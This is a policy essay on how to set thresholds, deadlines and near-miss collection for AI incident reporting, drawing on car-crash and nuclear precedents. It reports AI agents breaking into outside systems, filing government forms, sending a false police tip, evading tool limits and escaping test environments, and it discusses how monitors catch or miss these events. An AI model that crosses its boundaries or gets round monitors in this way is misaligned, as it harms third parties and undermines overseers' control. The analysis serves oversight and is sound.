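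It is unclear whether OpenAI reported another event from May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, using it as a makeshift discussion forum. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who, when discussing this case, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the event. The spokesperson may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. If the Commission published even a list of the reports it receives, with the date of each event, readers could check which events OpenAI had reported.

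### How the other cases came to light

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. More cases emerged during the fall, including the visa case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Hoefer explains that the model turned to the real form on a State Department website after the practice copy failed to load. It filed its 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised.

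Fischer and Presta describe two cases in which the developer was slow to disclose an incident. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared early findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to inform the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

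The table compares these cases with the false murder tip in Philadelphia. A dash marks a date that the accounts cited here don't give.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Those affected learned of it | Public learned of it | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | — | — | September 11 | Independent researchers |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | — | By October | October | Anthropic |
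| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | — | By July 16 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | — | A month before it told the government | A month after detection | By September 23 | OpenAI, by emailing the government |
| Google, Gemini | — | — | — | After nearly two months | *The Wall Street Journal*'s inquiry |

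In three of the six cases, outsiders exposed the incident first or at least prompted the developer to speak about it. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but it shows that a regulator who waits for developers to come forward can miss events that other people already know about.

Even if these events had counted as critical safety incidents, the state deadlines would have affected them unevenly. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it detected the tip, which is within California's 15-day limit but well past the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. OpenAI's month-long delay in Australia would have missed both limits. But the complaints were about the delay in telling the police and the Australian government, and a developer could meet every deadline without telling either, because the deadlines apply to reports to a state agency.

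The Gemini case raises a different problem, because all three states place the reporting duty on the developer. An outside laboratory that sees a model break out has no duty of its own to report it, so the developer depends on its testers to pass the information on. The Philadelphia case may fall outside the laws regardless of harm, because they cover only models above the 10²⁶ threshold, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

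### Washington's demand and its voluntary guidance

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies they must report incidents immediately and repair any damage promptly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that plainly requires companies to report a breakout, so the demand that they report had no clear legal basis.

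The next day, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. An event can qualify as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. Hoefer explains that the guidance excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, such as text hidden in a web page. It therefore separates a model someone tricked from one that crossed a boundary by itself. The guidance also creates channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies.

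Companies that follow the guidance will preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. By comparison, California's form only has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use.

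The Hugging Face attack easily fits the federal definition, because the agents took significant action that nobody had instructed and defeated the limits on their task. That definition is broad, but companies are free to ignore it, and the US definition that does bind them is narrow.

California's SB 53 could in principle make voluntary federal guidance binding. It allows the state to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and addresses catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow the substitute would break state law if it then failed to meet the federal standard. But each developer would have to opt in, and few are likely to choose a broader federal duty over California's narrower one.

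Of these measures, only the three state laws and the EU AI Act are binding. Michael's reporting process is still a plan, and OpenAI has only requested its amendment to SB 53. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits, but it is not a statute. Congress has not yet enacted any proposal for a federal reporting duty.

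Most other countries have made less progress. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What the cases can prove

The Hugging Face attack shows that California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow for its purpose. The legislature wrote that it wanted incident reports to alert the government when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The attack was such an event, but the state did not consider it reportable. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines will not fix this. If the same attack happened again in February 2027, three state laws would apply instead of one, but the developer might still not have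 to report it.

The cases do not show whether developers comply with SB 53. California keeps the reports confidential and has not yet published its first summary, so outsiders can't tell whether the state received any reports in 2026. The law may still have had effects that the cases don't show. Large developers must publish a plan for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and the state can penalize them for not following it. Some may have improved their monitoring as a result and found events they would otherwise have missed.

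The many voluntary disclosures also don't show that legal duties are unnecessary, because companies may disclose less when they are under less scrutiny. OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and other developers came forward while journalists and officials were paying close attention. OpenAI told the AI Office about its most famous incident but filed no formal report on RubyGems.

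The most serious limitation is that the table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed. All six involved another organization's website or computer systems, where outsiders could notice something. Failures that stayed inside a developer's own systems are missing, and there could be many of them or very few. The missing failures include the events in California's fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer. This is the only category that doesn't require harm, so it is the only one that could provide a warning before a disaster, but it is also the one outsiders are least able to check.

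## Where should the threshold and the deadline for reporting be set?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials concluded that the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Lawmakers who want companies to report such events need a different threshold. They also have to decide how long companies get to report an event and when that period starts.

### Four kinds of threshold

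A harm threshold is met once someone has suffered injury or loss. A significance threshold is met when someone judges an event important enough to report, as with materiality in securities law. An observable trigger is a listed event that anyone with the records could confirm, such as an airbag going off. An information threshold is met when news of the event would change the authorities' view of the risk.

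| Threshold | Example | Who decides | How a company can game it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious incident in the EU; three of California's four categories | Whoever establishes the harm and its cause | Dispute that the AI system caused the harm | Near misses, and harm the developer never sees |
| Significance | Materiality; the word "significant" in the US definition of a control incident | Usually the company | Decide slowly, or decide that the event was minor | Events that matter mainly to outsiders |
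| Observable trigger | Airbag deployment in a self-driving car | The regulator, when it writes the list | Classify the event under a heading that isn't on the list | Failures nobody thought to list |
| Information | Arnold and Llerena's proposal, described below | The company, guessing what officials already know | Say that the event revealed nothing new | Familiar failures, even as they become common |

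Harm thresholds work badly when an AI gives a user dangerous assistance, because the developer may never learn what the user did with it. Gomez and colleagues contrast these thresholds with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS, so officials don't have to wait for an outbreak.

An information threshold works well for warnings but produces poor statistics. The first time a model evades its monitoring, the news is startling and the company reports it. By the fiftieth time, officials know that models do this, so the company can reasonably stop reporting it. The number of reports would then fall while events became more frequent.

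### Crash reports as a working example

Reporting rules for driving automation already use observable triggers. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash involved any of the following:

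- a death
- someone going to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle needing a tow, if the crash involved an automated driving system

Less severe crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports. The reports cover crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

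The definitions close some loopholes. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't avoid reporting by having its software hand control back to the driver just before impact. A car that causes two others to collide counts as involved even if it touches neither. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so after 36 days the penalty for a single violation could exceed California's $1 million maximum for AI developers.

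The order still leaves out every failure that doesn't end in a crash. If a self-driving car runs a red light without hitting anything, the company doesn't have to report it, although NHTSA can investigate such events if it learns of them some other way.

The current version took effect in June 2025 and changed several of the rules. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the changes and the reasons for them.

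| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, hospital treatment and struck pedestrians or cyclists | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days, update if there is new information |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | Report all of them | Report those that meet the property-damage test |
| Level 2 crashes whose only trigger is a tow | Report | No report |
| Crashes known to several companies | Each company reports | One report is enough, unless another company has different information |
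| Months with nothing to report | Confirm that there was nothing | No report |

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. It found that duplicate reports from several companies did little to help investigations and sometimes caused confusion. But the changes also make the data harder for researchers to interpret. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may only reflect the new damage test. And without the monthly confirmations, an analyst can't easily distinguish a company that had no crashes from one that failed to report them.

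### What researchers could do with the data

Counting crashes takes more work than counting reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems to 2,668 separate crashes by removing 437 repeat versions of other reports, 363 filings about crashes that another filing already covered, and 305 filings outside the study's scope.

Companies also interpreted the same form differently. For cars with nobody at the wheel, Waymo entered "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would have found 456 driverless crashes, all but one of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576.

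Even a tow, which is easy to observe, turned out to be an ambiguous trigger for reporting because it can mean different things at different companies. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 only the other vehicle was. The difference doesn't show that the automated vehicles suffered more damage, because their operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

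Level 2 reports have a more serious problem, which NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send much more data back to the manufacturer than others. Under the same reporting rule, a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

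The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared automated vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers, using only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Just 22% of the 736 incidents they examined met that standard, and they could calculate a meaningful rate only for Waymo, which had volunteered its mileage (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

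The order required reports of minor crashes, so the study could discard them to make a fair comparison. Researchers can always apply a higher threshold to the data later, but they can't recover events that a high reporting threshold excluded.

Jang's study compared the mix of crashes without using mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were roughly a fifth to a half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. These results show how automated driving fails differently from human driving, but not whether it fails more often. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that accurate reports of events can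 still be unfit for ranking one system against another.

### Rare events hide a rising risk

A low threshold also makes it easier to notice that a risk is growing. Suppose severe AI incidents happen independently of one another, at an average of one a year. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events in a year with an average of λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

If severe incidents follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one a year (λ = 1), the chance of none in a given year is 36.8%, the chance of exactly one is also 36.8%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A year with two severe incidents is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. If the true average doubled to two, 41% of years would still have one incident or none.

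Now suppose a regulator also collects lesser control failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions without causing damage, and these average 100 a year.

| | Severe incidents | Lesser control failures |
|---|---|---|
| Usual yearly average | 1 | 100 |
| Range covering at least 95% of ordinary years | 0 to 3 | 80 to 120 |
| Average after the risk doubles | 2 | 200 |
| Chance that a year after doubling falls outside the ordinary range | 14% | Nearly 100% |

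A regulator who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about ten years of data on severe incidents alone to have an 84% chance of detecting the doubling. With data on lesser failures, she would detect it within a year.

The calculation assumes that companies detect and report a constant share of events, but better monitoring alone can raise the count. It also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for AI because one flaw can affect thousands of copies of an agent. A hundred failures with a single cause are closer to one event than to a hundred. A rise in lesser failures is a warning about severe ones only if they share causes.

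### Reporting before the facts are settled

Arnold and Llerena object to making a report depend on findings, such as deception, that usually require an investigation. Under their approach, deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The theft of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

Arnold and Llerena propose an information threshold instead. Companies would report events that were unexpected, that pointed to advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposed failures of safety or security. They think a wide threshold is reasonable where a report is short, as it is under the state laws, and would use narrow definitions only for more burdensome disclosures. Regulators could revise the list as they learned which events mattered.

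But "unexpected" is also open to argument. If an agent escapes a test, its developer can say it always considered escape possible. A list of observable triggers would leave less room for this. It might include an agent reaching a network its operator had closed to it, an agent using login details nobody had given it, or an outsider obtaining a model's weights. The first trigger would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring any finding about deception. None would have covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because the model was allowed to use the website. A list therefore needs a general category for surprises, and developers need to write down an agent's limits so that others can tell when it crosses them.

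A list of events also has to apply to the right companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law selects models by the resources used to train them, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do once it has tools and permissions. In deciding which systems to cover, they would consider an agent's autonomy, tools and where it operates. They also want reporting to extend along the supply chain, since the developer of a model that anyone can download may never see how it fails.

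### The case for starting narrow

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and expanding it after reviewing the first reports. They warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones.

A regulator can learn less from a broad reporting threshold than from a narrow one if the broad one brings in more reports than its staff can read. Suppose 20 incidents in a year deserve urgent attention, and the regulator has enough staff to read 500 reports. A broad threshold brings in 10,000 reports, including all 20 urgent ones. If the staff choose which reports to read at random, they can expect to find one of the 20. A narrow threshold brings in 100 reports, including only ten of the urgent ones, but the staff can read every report and find all ten.

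Reviewing reports can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the federal government's mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. Filing can be much cheaper. NHTSA expects 9,574 crash reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours and $250 of labor, or $2.4 million in total. But a crash report is mostly a form, and reconstructing what an AI agent did over several days could take far longer.

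The most troubling objection to a broad reporting duty is that it may discourage companies from looking for failures. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, and the law doesn't say how thorough these must be, it can report less by doing less thorough assessments. Arnold and Llerena, who favor wider reporting, raise this problem and propose minimum requirements for the assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that companies don't suffer for looking harder. Narrow thresholds don't remove the incentive, since a company can also fail to look for severe events.

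### Tiers and pooled events

Sorting reports into tiers answers much of the objection about floods of trivial reports. In the example above, the regulator's staff did badly because they chose reports at random. If the form had separated the 10,000 reports by observable facts, such as whether an agent had entered an outside organization's systems, the staff could have read the most serious group first and used the rest for statistics. NHTSA's five-day and monthly tracks divide crashes this way.

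The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial companies, shows how to set the boundary between tiers with numbers. Gomez and colleagues list its thresholds for technology incidents as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. A bank can check most of these against its own records. They also cover incidents of moderate size, whereas California's much higher threshold for catastrophic risk would exclude a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people.

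DORA also requires companies to pool incidents that have the same root cause. If a faulty software update causes five outages that cost a bank €30,000 each, none of them exceeds the €100,000 threshold, but together they cost €150,000. Without pooling, a company could stay below the threshold by treating one problem as many small ones.

Gomez and colleagues adapted this idea for AI. Their test criteria group incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context within a set period. This allowed them to assess Grok's deepfakes as one case and escalate it. The severity test required level 4 in at least one category of harm, but they report that the deepfakes reached only level 3, in several categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested partly on judgment.

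### Harms that never become an event

Pooling works when there are separate incidents to group, but some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No particular day or conversation marks the start of such a problem. A reporting threshold designed for separate incidents will either never be met or be met permanently, and neither outcome is useful to a regulator.

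One proposal is to borrow from finance, where companies track fraud losses against a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would continuously measure the rate of a defined harm and report an unusual change. If the tolerance were 0.09% of weekly users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would trigger a report, even though nobody could trace the rise to a single incident. Developers would first need to agree on definitions, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things, and collect enough data to establish a baseline.

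A tolerance based only on change will miss harm that is already widespread when monitoring begins, because the baseline includes it. Regulators could avoid this by also setting an absolute limit, as the Bank of England does when it requires companies to define how much disruption is intolerable.

### When should the clock start?

A reporting clock can start when an event occurs, when the company detects it, or when the company determines that it is reportable. Suppose an agent disables part of its own monitoring on June 1, an engineer notices on June 20, and the company's lawyers conclude on July 10 that the event meets the legal definition. If the company has five days to report, the report is due on June 6, June 25, or July 15, depending on which date starts the clock.

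| Clock starts at | Report due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | June 6 | The deadline passes before anyone knows of the event |
| Detection | June 25 | A company that detects less has less to report |
| Determination | July 15 | A company can delay the deadline by deliberating |

A reporting deadline that runs from the date of the incident would discourage companies from reviewing old records. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 72 days after the model sent it. With such a deadline, Anthropic would have discovered both the failure and that it had already missed the date for reporting it. Reports should include the date of the incident, but that date is a poor basis for penalties.

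Starting the deadline when a company determines that an incident is reportable gives the company the most control over when it reports. The SEC tries to limit this control by forbidding unreasonable delay in judging whether an incident is material, but outsiders rarely know when a company had enough information to decide.

NHTSA's reporting period starts when a company has notice of a crash, meaning it has received information from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. Under a similar rule for AI that listed attempted break-ins as a trigger, the researchers' allegation in the RubyGems case would have been enough to start the reporting period, even though OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the allegation. The rule doesn't help when nobody notices the event, so it works best alongside a duty to monitor.

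### A short notice, then a fuller report

A fast deadline suits a short notice better than a complete account. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company should send only a simple notice at first if reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The full report would follow once the company had resolved the incident, or when officials asked for it.

NHTSA's experience suggests the first deadline can be too short. Its one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also complained that haste made their reports less accurate. NHTSA concluded that five days would preserve most of the investigative value, partly because companies usually contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes. AI regulators can't count on companies to do the same, since OpenAI waited a month before telling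 the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A 24-hour rule for imminent danger therefore still makes sense.

Companies need a firm duty to complete the second report. NHTSA requires them to send whatever information they have by the first deadline and to update nine listed fields if they receive new information, but it doesn't require them to look for it. It expects updates to only 4% of its five-day reports on automated driving systems and 9% of those on Level 2 systems. Many crashes may need no update, but under this rule an incomplete first report can also become the permanent record. An AI disclosure regime could set a date for the full report and require the company to investigate before then. In that report, the company would address whether the model deceived its developer and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

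## What can near misses show, and how should they be collected?

Most near misses fall outside the AI incident laws because they harm nobody, but they are probably much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. If near misses also outnumber harmful events for AI agents, even by a much smaller ratio, regulators could learn how agents fail without waiting for someone to get hurt.

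### Three hard cases

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near-miss as an "occurrence which did not result in an SI control incident" but which "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". SI stands for super intelligence, the government's term for highly capable AI. The agencies therefore judge a near miss by how close it came to a loss of control, whereas Wei and Heim judge it by how close it came to harm.

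| Case | Federal definition | Harm-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocks an action outside the agent's task | Probably a near miss | Near miss, if the action could have caused harm |
| An action outside the task succeeds but harms nobody | Control incident, if significant | Near miss, if the action could have caused harm |
| Someone finds a weakness that no agent has used | Neither, because nothing has occurred | Hazard |

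Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Whether such an attempt was a near miss depends on whether the assessor takes the classifier into account. Without it, an incident may have been almost certain. If it catches 999 attempts in 1,000, the risk of an incident was only 0.1%. One company could therefore reasonably report every blocked attempt and another almost none.

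The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed are an example of the second case. They did no apparent harm, but the model had crossed a boundary, so the event fits the federal definition of an incident better than that of a near miss. Smaller crossings are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic also found that Claude had evaded limits in a tool for fetching web pages. If the evasion was too minor to be "significant", it was not an incident, and it was a near miss only if it risked leading to something worse.

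The third case leaves out some of the earliest warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four began with a configuration error that connected a test to the open internet, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. Until a model used the connection, there was no near miss to report under either definition. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems in nuclear power and civilian aerospace appear to accept hazards as well as incidents. They also warn that hazard reports can overwhelm a system, especially if many are really product complaints.

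### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Studying near misses can help prevent accidents only if the two share causes. Safety researchers call this assumption the common-cause hypothesis. *Accident versus near miss causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) tested it on incidents from Britain's railways. The researchers sorted the causes into 21 types and compared their proportions in near misses, events that caused damage, and events that caused injury or death. The proportions differed significantly for only three types. This supports the hypothesis, although a test like this can miss real differences in the rarer causes.

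A much older and stronger claim is that near misses and accidents occur in a fixed ratio. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the harmless accidents would reduce the major ones in proportion.

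Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the underlying records are no longer available, as Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich*. Manuele also questions how anyone could have counted accidents that injured no one. Later researchers found different ratios. Frank Bird's 1969 study of industrial accidents found 600 harmless events and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. Wei and Heim cite two health-care figures that are even further apart. One is the estimate of up to 300 to one. The other is from a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and about 18% did minor harm, or fewer than five harmless events for each harmful one. The hospital study counted only reported incidents, and staff may be more likely to report an event that hurt a patient.

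The ratio also depends on the hazard. A trip on a roof is much more likely to cause a serious injury than a trip on a flat floor. A company can therefore prevent hundreds of minor accidents without reducing its worst risk. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had treated its improving injury rates as evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

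AI developers could make the same mistake. A thousand cases of agents evading a download limit may be of little help in estimating the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Analysts need to group near misses by how the failure happened before using them to estimate the risk of more serious failures.

### How nuclear regulators weigh each event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids fixed ratios by assessing each event separately. It set up its accident-precursor program in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Analysts start with a model of the plant's safety systems, mark whatever failed in the event as failed, and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. They then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, severely damaging the reactor core. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least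 one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails 2% of the time, and its operators fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases. If these failures are independent, the probability of core damage is:

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

If one generator was already out for repairs, the probability is:

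0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The plant survives in both cases, but the second event was 50 times as dangerous. A simple count would treat them as equal.

The method also covers weaknesses that have not yet led to an event. If inspectors find that a pump would not have worked for the past month, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage during that month. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor vessel's lid. No accident followed, but the NRC estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

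The program's first study screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, less than 1% of the total.

### Forty near misses

Suppose an AI regulator learns of 40 near misses in a year, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm:

expected accidents = 40 × 1/200 = 0.2

If every year were like this one, there would be about one serious accident every five years. Assuming the events are independent, the chance of at least one serious accident in a single year is 1 − (199/200)^40, or about 18%.

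The average can hide large differences in risk between events. If 39 of the events each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm and the other had a 1 in 5 chance, the expected number of accidents would still be about 0.2. But that one event would account for 98% of the total, and preventing the other 39 would barely reduce it.

Estimating the 1 in 200 probability is harder. Suppose each agent still had to get past two safeguards, a network filter that misses 1 in 10 harmful actions and a human reviewer who misses 1 in 20. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 200, but that is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If the filter also misses everything the reviewer misses, the probability that both fail is 1 in 20, and the expected number of accidents from the 40 near misses is 2 instead of 0.2.

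Independence is especially doubtful when AI systems monitor one another, because a monitor that resembles the agent it watches may share its blind spots. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing environments.

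Nuclear engineers have decades of failure data on pumps and generators, and they can list most of the ways a plant might fail. But an AI agent chooses its own next step, so analysts may never think of the path it takes. Developers release new models every few months, which makes old failure rates unreliable. The amount of harm can also depend on luck, as it did with the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

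AI developers have the advantage of being able to rerun an event. They could put the agent back in the same situation inside a sealed copy of the environment, turn off the safeguard that stopped it, and record how often it goes on to cause simulated harm. They would need about 600 reruns, all without simulated harm, to be 95% confident that the probability of harm was below 1 in 200. Even then, the copy might leave out something important, or the model might recognize the test and behave differently.

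Without such data, a regulator could sort near misses into broad groups by the number of safeguards that remained. Under the federal guidance, organizations should establish severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but the guidance lists incident severity scores as an area for future work, so companies do not yet have a common scale.

### People find near misses reassuring

Good near-miss data can still lead to bad decisions. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

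In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that earlier rovers had survived such storms were more willing to take the risk, although the researchers had given everyone the same probability of damage. This result could partly reflect sensible reasoning, since past survival is some evidence of safety. But such reasoning does not explain the first experiment, in which participants knew that luck had saved the mission.

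The way a near miss is described can also affect how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious about hurricanes after a near miss that seemed to show resilience, and more cautious after one that made clear how close they had come to harm.

Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report, including the visa applications, had "minimal real-world impact", and ranked them well below its earlier break-ins. The ranking is reasonable, but a reader could easily conclude that the company's safeguards had worked. In the visa case, the model had already submitted the forms, and the damage was limited because they were incomplete and the State Department did not process them. Developers should therefore explain in near-miss reports what prevented the harm and whether it was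 something they controlled.

### Why a higher count can be good news

Yearly totals of near misses can mislead, because a rise may only reflect better monitoring or a more thorough search. Anthropic first reported three break-ins by its models, then found a fourth in transcripts (records of what a model did) that its original search had missed. The fourth happened in January, so the count rose in September without any new misbehavior.

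Better safeguards can also raise the number of near misses, by stopping events that would otherwise have become incidents.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to cross a boundary | 50 | 50 |
| Blocked (near misses) | 10 | 40 |
| Succeeded (control incidents) | 40 | 10 |

In this invented example, near misses quadruple while incidents fall by three-quarters. A regulator who saw only the near misses would think the company had become more dangerous. Publishing all three rows would prevent that mistake.

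### Individual reports or totals?

Regulators could require companies to report each near miss, invite voluntary reports, or ask for periodic totals. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and having independent investigators examine the serious ones. A legal duty gives companies less freedom to choose which failures to reveal, and an investigation can establish how close an event came to causing harm.

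A duty to report near misses is hard to enforce if the definition is vague. Wei and Heim describe what happened when NHTSA's rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems it had disputed. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable".

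Most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary, and Wei and Heim find broad agreement that companies and workers should not face punishment for reporting their own near misses. Voluntary reports can be candid and detailed, but participation varies widely. US railroads have a confidential system modeled on aviation's successful one, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The federal channels for reporting AI near misses are also voluntary. If only the most careful developers use them, the reports will contain little information about the rest of the industry.

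The size of developers' logs is a problem for both kinds of individual report. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no other cases as severe as the original four, but a search for near misses would have to include much milder events. If one in 1,000 of the flagged transcripts contained a near miss, Anthropic would have 9,200 to report, nearly as many as the crash reports and updates that NHTSA expects from all companies in a year.

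Other developers may have similar numbers. According to Johnson, many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026.

Periodic totals would make this volume manageable. Every quarter, developers could report the number of near misses of each type and the number of agent runs they had searched. If one flaw caused 3,000 identical attempts, the developer could list a single cause and 3,000 occurrences.

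Outsiders who see only totals can't reclassify the events or notice that one of them was new and alarming. Totals also depend heavily on the monitor that produces them. When a company replaces its monitor, it could run the old and new versions on the same month of logs. If the new one finds twice as many near misses, analysts will know to expect a jump in the next quarter's total.

A combination would work better than any of these methods alone. Companies would report totals for all near misses and write individual reports on those in which only one safeguard remained. The regulator would then request fuller accounts of a random sample of the others. Suppose it draws 200 from a company's list of 9,200, and 30 have the same cause. It can estimate that the cause accounts for about 15% of the list, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. It could not make that estimate from 200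 cases that the company had picked itself.

The sample would cover only near misses the company had recorded, so finding the others would require another method, such as auditing its logs. A voluntary channel would still be useful for outside testers, who may find weaknesses that no agent has used yet and that would never appear in a company's totals.

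## Which legal protections make reports more candid, and what do they cost?

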